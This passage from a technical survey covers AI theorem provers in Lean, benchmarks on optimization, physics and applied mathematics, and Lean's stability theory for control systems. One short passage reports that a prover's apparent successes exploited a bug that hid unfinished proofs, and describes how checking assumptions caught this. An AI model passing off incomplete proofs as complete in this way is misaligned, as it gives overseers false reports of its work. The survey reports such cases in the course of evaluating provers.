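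The failure of fine-tuning doesn't show that textbooks are bad training material. Language models wrote the Lean versions, so the unhelpful style may have come from them rather than from the textbooks. The same two books stayed in the data mixture that later worked.

### Expert iteration and preference training

The successful method, expert iteration, trains the prover mostly on proofs it generates itself. The current model searches for proofs of a large set of statements, Lean checks the proofs, and the model trains on the steps of those that pass. The improved model then searches again and finds some proofs that the previous version missed. Li and colleagues ran this loop on theorems from Mathlib and on nearly 7,000 problems in analysis and linear algebra that they had translated into Lean. Because the prover finds these proofs itself, they are close to its own style, so it learns new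 subject matter without having to imitate another author's writing.

Xin, Zheng and colleagues used this loop to train BFS-Prover-V2 and found that after many rounds the model stopped finding new kinds of proof. To fix this, they had the best model solve all the old problems again, kept only the most informative steps, and trained a fresh copy on those. Li and colleagues needed only two rounds of the loop to get most of the benefit, and the first round helped far more than the second.

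Expert iteration trains the prover only on successful steps. The next stage, preference training, also uses unsuccessful ones. For each state on a successful proof path, Li and colleagues pair the tactic that led to the proof with a tactic that the search tried from the same state without success. Some of the rejected tactics caused an error in Lean. Others, like the split sum above, were valid but did not lead to a proof within the search budget. The original BFS-Prover had trained only against tactics that caused errors, so the valid but unproductive ones are the main addition.

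The training uses direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred tactic more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model. If w is the preferred tactic, l the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the frozen copy, the quantity to minimize is

−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β, set to 0.01, controls the strength of the preference. A rejected tactic might still have led to a proof if the search had run longer. The method favours steps that lead to a proof quickly, so it could penalize an unusual idea that takes longer to work.

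The ratios in this formula become unstable when the frozen copy gave some token in a tactic a tiny probability. To keep such tokens from dominating the training, Li and colleagues give each token a weight of roughly 1.08 divided by its perplexity, with a maximum of 1. A token to which the frozen copy gave a probability of 93% or more counts in full, while one at 10% counts for about a ninth as much.

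### What the prover gained and kept

| Version | One search | 32 searches | Algorithm analysis, 32 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2-7B | 13.25% | 32.00% | 16.67% |
| After expert iteration | 28.75% | 50.00% | 40.97% |
| With ordinary preference training added | 31.00% | 52.00% | 42.36% |
| With unproductive steps penalized | 36.25% | 53.50% | 47.22% |
| With token weights as well | 37.75% | 55.25% | 48.61% |

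With 32 searches, the final model solved 221 problems, compared with 128 for the original. Expert iteration accounts for 72 of the 93 extra problems and preference training for 21. Preference training contributed a larger share with a single search, 36 of 98 extra problems, as one would expect from a method that mainly puts the branches in a better order. Algorithm analysis gained the most, going from 24 solved problems to 70. Li and colleagues suggest that proofs in this group need long chains of tactics, where a bad branch does more harm.

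The differences between the kinds of preference training are less certain. The last two rows of the table differ by seven problems at 32 searches. When Xin, Xi and colleagues repeated runs of the earlier BFS-Prover on miniF2F, the scores varied by three to four percentage points. Li and colleagues also compared settings for the token weights on OptBench itself, which may inflate the final score slightly. The gain from expert iteration is far too large to be explained by run-to-run variation or by this tuning. Yang and colleagues also found that one round of expert iteration substantially raised two other provers' scores on FormalML, even though the training problems came from five Lean projects that did not include Optlib.

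The training and test material may overlap slightly. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, Mathlib has absorbed at least one file from Optlib, and Mathlib supplied many of the training statements. The overlap could have helped with a few lemmas, but it is unlikely to explain 93 of them.

Retraining did not measurably weaken the prover on other benchmarks. Its miniF2F score stayed the same with 32 searches and rose slightly with one. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate textbook exercises, it went from 42 solved problems to 49 with 32 searches and from 21 to 31 with one. One of the new solutions shows that there are infinitely many permutations of the natural numbers, which has little to do with optimization. Li and colleagues attribute this proof to similar arguments in the *Analysis I* material.

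These results support the second of the three claims about transfer, that the training method works on a new subject given new data. They are weaker evidence for the value of competition training itself, because every version of OptProver started from the same competition-trained model. Nobody knows how a model without that background would have done after the same retraining.

### From optimization to control theory

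The case for extending the result to control rests on a real similarity between the proofs. Gradient descent, the basic algorithm of optimization, repeatedly replaces the current point x by x − a∇f(x), where ∇f is the gradient and a is the step size. Suppose that the gradient never changes faster than l times the distance moved, and that a is at most 1/l. Then the new value of f is at most

f(x) − a‖∇f(x)‖² + (la²/2)‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ f(x) − (a/2)‖∇f(x)‖²

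This inequality, Yang and colleagues' worked example, is a discrete-time Lyapunov argument. The energy-like function, f minus its minimum, falls at every step unless the gradient is zero. Since the total fall cannot exceed the starting value, the gradient must tend to zero.

More advanced convergence proofs have the same structure. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026) present a new accelerated gradient method in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, and their proof explicitly uses a Lyapunov sequence V₀ ≥ V₁ ≥ … ≥ V_N. The starting value is at most a multiple of the squared distance from the solution, and the final value is at least a multiple of the squared gradient. To show that the sequence never rises, they write each decrease as a sum of quantities already known to be non-negative. An engineer proving that a controller's Lyapunov function decreases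 often looks for the same kind of sum.

OptProver's results are therefore encouraging for the third part of a controller proof, the inequalities, and to some extent for the certificate theorem in discrete time. But many of the algorithm problems in OptBench are single steps of a convergence proof. In one, the prover is given that f never rises from one iteration to the next and must prove a lower bound on the sum of its values, which follows by a short induction. In a controller proof, someone would first have to prove that the function never rises. Since a full proof needs every step, a 49% success rate on such steps doesn't mean that the prover could complete half of all convergence proofs.

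The similarity does not extend to continuous time. There, gradient descent becomes the differential equation x' = −∇f(x), and f changes along its solutions at the rate −‖∇f(x)‖². This calculation is shorter than the one above, but the proof also needs the existence of solutions and the continuous-time certificate theorem. OptBench tests neither, and its problems have no plant to measure.

Expert iteration could be hard to start on those missing parts. It needs statements rather than finished proofs, which helps in a subject with little Lean material, but the current model has to prove some of those statements to produce training data. BFS-Prover-V2 solved a third of OptBench before any retraining. If it solved almost none of the theorems about trajectories, expert iteration would need easier intermediate lemmas or proofs from elsewhere, and proofs from elsewhere would bring back the problem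 of style.

OptProver is also a small model, with seven billion parameters, and Li and colleagues compared it only with others of about that size. A larger model might learn from textbook proofs without losing what it had learned before, or might not need retraining at all. Kim and colleagues produced complete Lean proofs of two convergence theorems using the general models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with no extra training. Those models had a great deal of help, including numerical solutions that already contained the outline of a proof, and researchers approved each stage. Larger agentic systems can also be tested on a broader range of applied problems, such as those in *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

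The experiments ran on Lean 4.10.0, while *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (2026) reports tests on version 4.34.1 in October. A prover trained on an old version's theorem names and tactics will make mistakes in a new one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) also lists a change to how Lean compares types that is likely to need attention when people move old code. Anyone building on OptProver would probably have to repeat much of the expert iteration on a current version. Newer Lean also has stronger automation for routine steps, which could raise the scores of both the original and retrained provers, so the 23-point gain may change.

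## Applied mathematics and physics problems: CAM-Bench and LeanPhysBench

OptBench drew on a finished Lean library, so its definitions were already in place. Engineers more often start from a textbook or a design document, where many of the assumptions are stated earlier in the text. Long and colleagues built CAM-Bench, published in May 2026, from textbook exercises of this kind. It has 1,000 Lean theorems to prove, drawn from 778 exercises in optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis. Control theory is not among its subjects, but many of the exercises concern positive definite matrices, which engineers use to write Lyapunov functions for linear systems, and others concern the convergence of algorithms.

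### Recovering what the textbook assumed

One CAM-Bench exercise is to prove that "the coefficient matrix in (14.16)" is nonsingular exactly when A has full row rank, but the matrix appears elsewhere in the book. To make such exercises self-contained, Long and colleagues built a pipeline of language models. It finds the references in an exercise, fetches the passages they point to, and follows the references in those passages up to a fixed depth. It then merges everything into one statement, adds the assumptions that the context supports, and translates the result into Lean piece by piece. It makes repairs whenever the compiler reports an error or a reviewing model flags a problem.

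In this exercise, the matrix turned out to be

[ 0 Aᵀ I ; A 0 0 ; S 0 X ]

where semicolons separate the rows of blocks and X and S are diagonal matrices. The pipeline's first version allowed any diagonal X and S. If both are zero, the bottom row is zero and the matrix is singular whatever A is, so the statement was false. The book's chapter takes the diagonal entries to be positive, and the pipeline restored that condition after the review. Models of machines rely on similar unstated conditions, such as a positive mass.

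Of 1,550 exercises, 26.5% passed the first review and 54.3% were usable after repairs. Long and colleagues dropped the others, in some cases because the pipeline could not recover the context. The scores therefore exclude some of the exercises that depended most on the rest of the book.

The reviewing model also missed things. One exercise is to show that six distinct points on a line do not determine a quadratic function of two variables uniquely. The first Lean version lacked a pair of brackets, so it did not really require the points to lie on a line. The reviewer caught this, and Long and colleagues print the corrected version as an example of a successful repair. Lightly rewritten, it is:

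```lean
theorem six_points (P : Fin 6 → ℝ × ℝ)
    (line : ∃ A B C : ℝ, (A ≠ 0 ∨ B ≠ 0) ∧
      ∀ i, A * (P i).1 + B * (P i).2 = C)
    (distinct : Function.Injective P) :
    ∃ q₁ q₂ : ℝ × ℝ → ℝ, q₁ ≠ q₂ ∧ ∀ i, q₁ (P i) = q₂ (P i) := by sorry
```

This target doesn't require q₁ and q₂ to be quadratic. We can prove the theorem without using the line by taking q₁ to be zero everywhere and q₂ to be zero except at some seventh point. If other targets have similar flaws, some of the successful proofs on CAM-Bench establish less than the textbook asked.

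### Informal answers and checked proofs

When the models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, they solved between 70.0% and 83.8% of the exercises in one attempt, as judged by a language model. Their Lean scores were far lower. An exercise counts as solved in Lean only if every theorem in its file has a complete proof.

| System | Setting | Solved in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | "pass@32" | 2.25% |
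| GPT-5.4 | "pass@32" | 11.70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | "pass@32" | 18.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "pass@32" | 19.28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | "pass@32" | 19.67% |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent | up to 40 turns with tools | 44.00% |
| Aristotle | eight hours each, 200 exercises | 62.5% |
| M2F | eight hours each, 200 exercises | 71.5% |

A lenient grader may have inflated the informal scores, but probably not by 50 points. Most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of turning a correct argument into Lean.

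The label "pass@32" is misleading. Long and colleagues call the attempts independent in one place, but elsewhere they describe up to 32 repair turns for each missing proof, with Lean's error messages fed back to the model. GPT-5.4 therefore received compiler errors in both settings, so they can't by themselves explain its rise from 11.70% in the ordinary setting to 44.00% as an agent. The agent could also decide when to search the library and test fragments of a proof before submitting one. It used about 1.96 million tokens per exercise, compared with 0.26 to 0.70 million for the models in the ordinary setting, so some of the gain may come from using more tokens.

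M2F and Aristotle are dedicated proving systems that can work for hours and add their own supporting lemmas. On the same 200 randomly chosen exercises, M2F solved 119 within an hour and 143 within eight hours, while Aristotle solved 72 within an hour and 125 within eight. M2F ran out of time on 42 of its 57 failures, so a longer limit might have raised its score. Aristotle ran out of time on only 26 of its 75 failures. Chenyi Li worked on both CAM-Bench and M2F, but the two systems faced the same checks.

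In July 2025 Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, with proofs checked in Lean. Six problems are a small sample, and Aristotle's version and computing budget may have differed between the two tests. Still, IMO problems are much harder mathematically than most textbook exercises on convexity or matrices, so Aristotle's failure on three-eighths of the exercises probably has a cause other than mathematical difficulty.

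### Why the proofs failed

Long and colleagues sorted the failures into three overlapping groups, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of failure | Models at "pass@32" | M2F | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misused library results | 72.6% | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| Errors of type or representation | 50.8% | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Loss of control over a long proof | 71.5% | 68.4% | 69.3% |

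In the first group, the model's mathematics is typically sound, but it cites a theorem that does not exist. For example, one model had to prove that the gradient of a convex function is monotone and cited `monotoneOn_gradient`, which is not in Mathlib. The second group, representation errors, covers mismatched matrix dimensions, missing conversions between number types, and unproved side conditions. The groups are hard to separate, since the printed example of a representation error also fails because it cites theorems that don't exist.

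An example of lost control is Aristotle's attempt at a theorem on Newton's method, which looks for a root of f by repeatedly replacing x with x − f(x)/f'(x). Suppose that f(x) = xᵐg(x) with g(0) ≠ 0, so that zero is a root repeated m times. One step of the method then multiplies x by

1 − xᵐ⁻¹g(x)/f'(x)

and the theorem follows if this factor tends to 1 − 1/m, because the error then shrinks by a nearly constant proportion at every step. Aristotle proved several supporting lemmas, but not the limit. On paper the limit takes a line. The product rule gives f'(x) = xᵐ⁻¹(m g(x) + x g'(x)), and the last term vanishes at the root if g is smooth. In Lean, the proof has to carry that condition through a chain of lemmas about derivatives and about the sequence that the method produces. Proofs that a closed loop converges have a similar structure.

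Agentic proving made all three kinds of failure rarer because far fewer proofs failed overall. M2F failed on 28.5% of the files, compared with more than 80% in the ordinary setting. Among the remaining failures, the share with library errors was much smaller and the share with type errors was somewhat smaller. Searching Mathlib and reading Lean's messages directly address both kinds of error. Loss of control still occurred in about 70% of failures, making it the main remaining obstacle for these systems.

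### Analysis and probability by autumn 2026

Those results come from early 2026 models, and models have improved a great deal since. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 Lean problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, including 56 in real analysis and 34 in probability. In March the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5% of them. Vals AI's live leaderboard, *ProofBench*, now uses a revised version with a private set of 100 problems. On 29 October it listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Aleph Prover at 100%, and GPT-6 Astra at 99%. Sonnet 5.5 took about six minutes and cost about 56 cents per problem.

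Scores from the two versions are not comparable, but the revised version also includes scores for older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 18.38% of CAM-Bench, scores 26% on the revised version, and Gemini 4 Argon scores 99%, so the CAM-Bench figures are probably well below what current models could achieve. General models have also overtaken Aristotle, which scored 86%, although only Aristotle could search the web.

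Neither source gives scores by subject, but a perfect score means that the problems in every subject were solved. The analysis in these problems is not trivial. One problem is to find a bounded continuous function on the positive numbers that tends to zero, but so slowly that the integral of |f|ᵖ is infinite for every p > 0. A model chose f(x) = 1/log(x + 2) and proved that (log(x + 2))ᵖ ≤ (2p)ᵖx for every x > 2, so fᵖ is at least a constant times 1/x, whose integral diverges. The Lean proof takes about 65 lines and consists mostly of inequalities between real numbers, much like what must be proved to verify a certificate.

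Ravi and colleagues chose only problems that could be stated and proved with the existing Mathlib. The perfect scores show that analysis and probability are no longer obstacles in themselves, at least at this level and where Mathlib covers them. A proof about a controller can also need general theorems that Mathlib lacks.

Some weaker models fail for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% on ProofBench even though nearly every proof it submitted was correct. It usually used all 40 of its turns without submitting anything. Other models repeatedly searched for theorems that do not exist.

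### Physics problems with units

A model of a machine contains forces, masses and lengths as well as plain numbers. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether competition-trained provers could handle such quantities. Its benchmark, LeanPhysBench, has 200 problems from university textbooks and physics olympiads. The accompanying library, PhysLib, gives each physical quantity its own type and includes some physical laws, mainly from mechanics. Each model had 16 attempts per problem with the library in the prompt and 16 without it.

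| Model | Without PhysLib | With PhysLib |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 9.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o (general) | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (general) | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | 7.5% | 39.5% |

The competition-trained provers were ahead without the library, but with it they were far behind the best general models. Li, Liu and colleagues report that the library raised scores by an average of 11.75 points across eight models, but the provers gained only about three points each, while the two best general models gained more than 30. Claude and Gemini apparently had enough mathematical ability and lacked only the definitions, while the provers could make little use of the definitions even when they had them. The provers solved a few of the 34 hardest olympiad problems and the three general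 models in the table solved none, but no prover solved more than three, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested the same kinds of prover on competition and physics problems in one set-up. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 82.4% of miniF2F with 32 attempts and 15.0% of LeanPhysBench with 16 attempts and the library. Kimina-Prover was almost 20 points behind it on miniF2F but only 1.5 points behind on physics, so Goedel-Prover's large lead in competition mathematics mostly disappeared. Goedel-Prover did even worse on PutnamBench, solving 18 of 659 problems, but those problems are mathematically hard, whereas many LeanPhysBench problems need only a line or two of arithmetic once the units are handled.

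Vamshi and Yang also found that four of DeepSeek-Prover's 13 apparent successes on PutnamBench exploited a bug that hid an unfinished proof. Searching the files for the word `sorry` did not catch them, but checking Lean's list of the assumptions behind each theorem did.

Competition-trained provers did better on a different set of physics problems. In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 250 lemmas from PhysLean, a Lean library that covers areas such as relativity and quantum field theory. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 34.0% with 16 attempts, compared with 34.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26.4% for GPT-5. The prompts were short, and each contained the code preceding the lemma in its file. But the general models led in quantum field theory, where the prompts were about a third longer. The provers' disadvantage may therefore depend on how much new material they are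 given at once, as it did on TaoBench.

Zhang and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-Prover on about 5,500 physics lemmas. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each proof that Lean accepts, raised its score from 85 lemmas to 91. Fine-tuning on proofs by people and other provers lowered it to 69, while fine-tuning on the model's own successful proofs raised it to 89. The gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the loss of 16 lemmas matches what happened when OptProver's developers fine-tuned on textbook proofs.

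### Physical laws as assumptions

LeanPhysBench problems often require less physics than they appear to, because the statement supplies the relevant laws as assumptions. One problem concerns a rope wound n times around a post, with a heavy mass M on one end and a light mass m on the other. Because of friction, the tension T grows with the angle at the rate μT, and the task is to show how many turns balance the two masses. Here it is in Lean, lightly rewritten and without units:

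```lean
theorem capstan (T : ℝ → ℝ) (M m g μ n : ℝ)
    (pos : 0 < M ∧ 0 < m ∧ 0 < g ∧ 0 < μ)
    (light : T 0 = m * g)
    (heavy : T (2 * Real.pi * n) = M * g)
    (ode : ∀ s, deriv T s = μ * T s)
    (solved : Real.log (T (2 * Real.pi * n) / T 0)
      = μ * (2 * Real.pi * n)) :
    n = Real.log (M / m) / (2 * Real.pi * μ) := by sorry
```

The assumption `ode` is the differential equation, and `solved` is its solution. One can complete the proof without `ode` by substituting the two tensions into `solved` and rearranging, so the problem tests only algebra, even though its statement includes a differential equation.

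Deleting `solved` would not fix this, because the theorem would then be false. Lean assigns the derivative zero to a function at any point where it has no derivative, so T could drop to zero at a single point, jump to any value immediately after, and still satisfy `ode`. A correct version would also have to assume that T is differentiable. Success on problems like this one is evidence of how well a prover handles the inequalities in a controller proof, but almost no evidence of how well it handles the existence of solutions or the certificate theorem.

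More recent work covers much more physics. Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *AxQM*, used AI to formalize most of a standard textbook on quantum computing and released 1,019 of the theorems as a benchmark. One exercise is to show that every quantum channel, a map from quantum states to quantum states, leaves some state unchanged. The book suggests Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which Mathlib lacks. The Lean proof instead averages a state with its first n images under the channel. As n grows, the channel changes this average less and less, so a limit of the averages is a state the channel leaves unchanged. A result can therefore sometimes be proved without a theorem that Mathlib lacks. But the whole collection is finite-dimensional linear algebra, which Mathlib covers well.

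Yin and colleagues also found faulty statements in other physics benchmarks. One task was to prove that a quantum algorithm transforms a combination of two inputs correctly, but the statement assumes the algorithm's effect on each input instead of constructing the algorithm. Another was to show that an error f(m) is at most K/m for some constant K. The Lean version lets K depend on m, so K = m·f(m) always works.

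A definition of stability can go wrong in the same way if it lets the starting distance δ depend on the trajectory. For any trajectory that starts away from the target, an author can then choose δ smaller than its starting distance, so the condition holds automatically. Lean would accept the proof even if the system is unstable.

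## Stability theory in Lean and the missing theorems on differential equations

A definition of stability is less likely to contain such a mistake if it comes from a shared library, where other people have read it and used it in proofs. Mathlib had no such definition when Hoang (2024) asked about it on the Lean community's forum, in *Formalization of Lyapunov's second method for stability*. Another user replied that Mathlib contained little about differential equations or dynamical systems. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, have since released an open-source control library that includes what they believe is the first stability theory in Lean.

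Their library supplies the second part of a controller proof, the certificate theorem. The first part, proving that solutions exist, depends on theorems about differential equations, several of which Mathlib still lacked in mid-2026.

### Stability by neighbourhoods

Textbooks define stability with distances, as in the Lean definition given earlier for x' = −x³. A target x₀ is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that trajectories starting within δ of x₀ stay within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if every trajectory that starts close enough to x₀ also converges to it.

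Doll and Shames considered this too narrow for a library. It assumes continuous time, so it leaves out controllers that act in steps. It also covers only single points, whereas a walking robot should settle into a gait, which is a loop of states.

Their definition uses neighbourhoods instead. A neighbourhood of x₀ is any set that contains all the states within some positive distance of x₀. The state x₀ is stable if for every neighbourhood U there is a neighbourhood W such that trajectories starting in W stay in U. In Lean, lightly rewritten, and with `Φ t x` for the state that the flow reaches at time t from x, this becomes:

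```lean
def IsStableOn (Φ : ι → X → X) (I : Set ι) (l : Filter X) : Prop :=
  ∀ s ∈ l, ∃ s' ∈ l, ∀ t ∈ I, ∀ x ∈ s', Φ t x ∈ s
```

Here `l` is a filter, the abstraction that Mathlib uses for limits. If `l` consists of the neighbourhoods of a point or a set, the definition describes the stability of that point or set. The times `ι` can be real numbers or whole numbers. The starting set `s'` comes before the time and the state in the formula, so `s'` cannot depend on the trajectory.

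The library also includes proofs that this definition is equivalent to the ε–δ one, both for points and for compact sets (in ordinary n-dimensional space, the closed and bounded sets). A prover can therefore use either form, which may help because provers on TaoBench succeeded at different rates on limits stated with ε–δ and with filters. The equivalences are also good evidence that the abstract definition means what an engineer expects.

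### Lyapunov's theorem by sublevel sets

The library's version of Lyapunov's theorem concerns a map Φ, with Φ(t₀, x) = x at the starting time t₀, and a set K of target states. K is stable if some function V of the state meets four conditions:

1. V is continuous.
2. V is zero on K and positive everywhere else.
3. V never rises along Φ.
4. For some δ₀ > 0, the states with V ≤ δ₀ form a compact set.

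The proof uses the sublevel sets of V, where S(δ) is the set of states with V ≤ δ. The main step is to show that every neighbourhood U of K contains one of these sets.

Suppose that some U contains none of them. Then for every n there is a state aₙ outside U with V(aₙ) ≤ 1/(n + 1). For large n, these states lie in the compact set S(δ₀), so a subsequence converges to some state p. Since V is continuous, V(p) = 0, so p is in K. But then the subsequence eventually enters U, which contradicts the choice of the aₙ.

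To finish the proof, we choose δ so that S(δ) lies inside U. A trajectory that starts in S(δ) stays there, and so stays in U, because V never increases along it. S(δ) is a neighbourhood of K because V is continuous.

The usual proof, given earlier, assumes that the trajectory is continuous, because a state that jumps could skip over the states at distance exactly ε. Doll and Shames never use continuity of Φ, so their theorem also covers hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with jumps, such as a walking robot whose velocities change abruptly when a foot hits the ground. Doll and Shames also found their proof easier to write in Lean because it needs no estimates of distances.

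The fourth condition is needed because a jump can lower V while moving the state far from the target. For example, V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴) is zero only at x = 0 but also shrinks towards zero as x grows, so a jump from x = 0.1 to x = 100 lowers V from about 0.01 to about 0.0001. For this V, every set S(δ) contains states arbitrarily far from the target, so none is compact and the theorem does not apply.

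The same theorem covers discrete time. The sampled version of the earlier example follows the rule next x = x − hx³, where h is the time between readings, and Φ(n, x) is the result of applying this rule n times. With V(x) = x², one step multiplies V by (1 − hx²)², which is at most 1 exactly when x² ≤ 2/h. States in that range therefore stay in it, and if we take it as the whole state space, all four conditions hold and zero is stable. For h = 0.1 the range ends at about 4.47, which is consistent with the earlier calculation, where a start at 5 moved farther and farther away.

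Φ exists in this example because one can always apply the rule again. The general theorem assumes that Φ exists for every time and state. Anyone who applies it to a differential equation has to construct Φ and prove that it follows the equation. Hybrid systems have a similar problem. For example, a bouncing ball that loses a fixed share of its speed at each bounce makes infinitely many bounces in a finite time, and the model must specify what happens after that time.

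### LaSalle's principle and the small-gain theorem

For many mechanical systems, the natural V stops decreasing at some states other than the target. For example, a mass on a spring with friction, with position x and velocity v, can follow the equations x' = v and v' = −x − v. Its energy V = (x² + v²)/2 changes at the rate xv + v(−x − v) = −v². This rate is zero whenever the mass is momentarily at rest, even if the spring is stretched, so the Lie derivative is not strictly negative away from the target.

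LaSalle's invariance principle handles such cases. If a trajectory stays in a compact set and V never rises, the trajectory approaches the largest set of states that the system can stay in forever without V changing. For the spring, V stays constant only if v stays zero. Then v' is zero too, so x must be zero, and the mass settles at the target. The library includes the principle for both points and sets. Doll and Shames followed the argument that Cohen and Rouhling had formalized in 2017 in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq.

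The other main result in the library, the small-gain theorem, concerns signals rather than states. Engineers often split a complicated machine into components and measure how much each one amplifies its input. A component has gain γ and bias β if, up to any time t, the size of its output is at most β plus γ times the size of its input. Size means an Lᵖ norm, which for p = 2 is the square root of the integral of the squared signal.

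Connect two components G₁ and G₂ in a feedback loop with outside inputs e₁ and e₂. The signals u₁ and u₂ that enter the components satisfy

u₁ = e₁ − G₂(u₂) and u₂ = e₂ + G₁(u₁)

Writing ‖u‖ for the size of u up to time t, we get

‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖e₁‖ + γ₂‖u₂‖ + β₂
‖u₂‖ ≤ ‖e₂‖ + γ₁‖u₁‖ + β₁

Putting the second line into the first and collecting the terms in ‖u₁‖ gives

(1 − γ₁γ₂)‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖e₁‖ + γ₂(‖e₂‖ + β₁) + β₂

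If γ₁γ₂ < 1, we can divide by 1 − γ₁γ₂ to bound u₁, and the same steps bound u₂. For example, with γ₁ = 2, γ₂ = 0.4 and no bias, ‖u₁‖ is at most 5‖e₁‖ + 2‖e₂‖. One component may amplify signals as long as the other reduces them enough.

This algebra is easy for a competition-trained prover. In Lean it takes one hint:

```lean
theorem loop_bound (u₁ u₂ e₁ e₂ g₁ g₂ b₁ b₂ : ℝ) (pos : 0 ≤ g₂)
    (h₁ : u₁ ≤ e₁ + g₂ * u₂ + b₂)
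    (h₂ : u₂ ≤ e₂ + g₁ * u₁ + b₁) :
    (1 - g₁ * g₂) * u₁ ≤ e₁ + g₂ * (e₂ + b₁) + b₂ := by
  nlinarith [mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left h₂ pos]
```

Most of the difficulty lies in connecting the inequality to signals. Mathlib's Lᵖ space treats two functions as the same if they differ only on a negligible set of times, so automation such as the `ring` tactic cannot simplify sums of its elements point by point. Doll and Shames therefore use ordinary functions and state separately that each has a finite norm on bounded time intervals. An AI prover that starts from Mathlib alone would have to discover this representation itself. Such choices of representation caused many of the failures on CAM-Bench.

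Textbook versions usually also assume that the loop is well-posed, meaning that every pair of outside inputs produces exactly one pair of signals. Doll and Shames drop this assumption by proving the bound for any signals that satisfy the loop equations. As they point out, the idea goes back to earlier work in control theory, but it greatly simplifies the formal proof. It also leaves open whether such signals exist. Their theorem covers only signals with a finite norm on bounded stretches of time, which excludes signals like 1/(1 − t). If an input leads only to signals of that kind, the theorem holds for it vacuously.

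### What Mathlib proves about differential equations

Mathlib's main existence result is the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which guarantees a solution of x' = f(t, x) for a limited time. Mathlib's *Picard-Lindelöf (Cauchy-Lipschitz) Theorem* requires f to be continuous in t and to satisfy two bounds in a ball of radius a around the starting state. The size of f must be at most L, and f must be Lipschitz, which means that its values at two states differ by at most a constant K times the distance between the states. A solution then exists for any time T with L·T ≤ a. This condition keeps the solution in the ball, since a state moving at speed L or less cannot leave before time a/L.

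The proof rewrites the differential equation as an integral equation. It starts with a guess α for the trajectory and repeatedly replaces α(t) with x₀ + ∫ f(τ, α(τ)) dτ, where the integral runs from the starting time to t. The guesses converge to a curve that this operation leaves unchanged, and that curve solves the differential equation.

Work on flows came later, in January 2025, when Yin (2025) announced in *existence of local flows* a rewrite of this part of Mathlib that produces solutions from all nearby starting states on one shared time interval. Yin and Kudryashov (2026) describe the result in *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean*. It is about 2,500 lines of Lean, some already in Mathlib and some still under review. They also cover uniqueness through Grönwall's inequality, which implies that two solutions starting a distance δ apart are at most δ·exp(Kt) apart after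 time t, so solutions with the same starting state (δ = 0) are identical.

Mathlib lacks theorems on global existence, which guarantee that a solution continues for all future time. As of June 2026, its page *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs* contained a uniqueness theorem for solutions defined at all times, but every existence theorem on the page was local. Doll and Shames concluded in July that a sorry-free stability result for fixed points of differential equations was not yet possible. They plan to contribute the missing theory, and Mathlib changes daily, so the situation may have improved by December.

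*ODE to Joy* (Yin 2026), a talk from May, includes two theorems that come close. One gives a global flow on compact spaces, such as a circle of angles. But a robot joint has a velocity as well as an angle, and velocities have no upper limit, so its state space is not compact. The other gives global solutions if there is a single ε > 0 such that every starting state has a solution on the interval from −ε to ε. That condition fails even for x' = −x³. Its solutions exist for all future time, but going backwards, a solution that starts at x₀ ≠ 0 reaches infinity at time −1/(2x₀²), which is −0.005 for x₀ = 10. This time approaches 0 as x₀ grows, so no single ε works for all starting states.

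Mathlib's local theorem also requires f to be continuous in time, which fails when a digital controller changes its command abruptly. If x' = u(t), where u is 1 until time 1 and −1 afterwards, x rises to 1 and then falls, and it has no derivative at the corner. For a few such switches, an author can join solutions end to end. For inputs that are merely measurable, a much weaker condition than continuity, the standard tool is Carathéodory's existence theorem, which requires x to satisfy only the integral form of the equation. Doll and Shames report that Mathlib lacks this theorem too. They need it to turn a differential equation with inputs into the kind of component that appears in the small-gain theorem.

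Other gaps appear in lean-eval, a public benchmark of hard theorems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions. Mathlib lacks Peano's theorem, which gives a local solution when f is merely continuous, according to lean-eval's *Peano existence theorem for ODEs*. It also lacks the Hadamard–Perron theorem, which describes the states that approach or leave an equilibrium, according to lean-eval's *Local stable/unstable sets at a hyperbolic fixed point (set-level Hadamard–Perron)*. Mathlib has all these gaps despite containing, by Yin's count, 399,000 theorems and definitions.

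### Ruling out escape to infinity

A global existence theorem must exclude equations such as x' = x² with x(0) = 1. The solution is x(t) = 1/(1 − t), since its derivative is 1/(1 − t)², the square of x. It reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it grows without bound as t approaches 1, so it cannot be extended to t = 1 or beyond.

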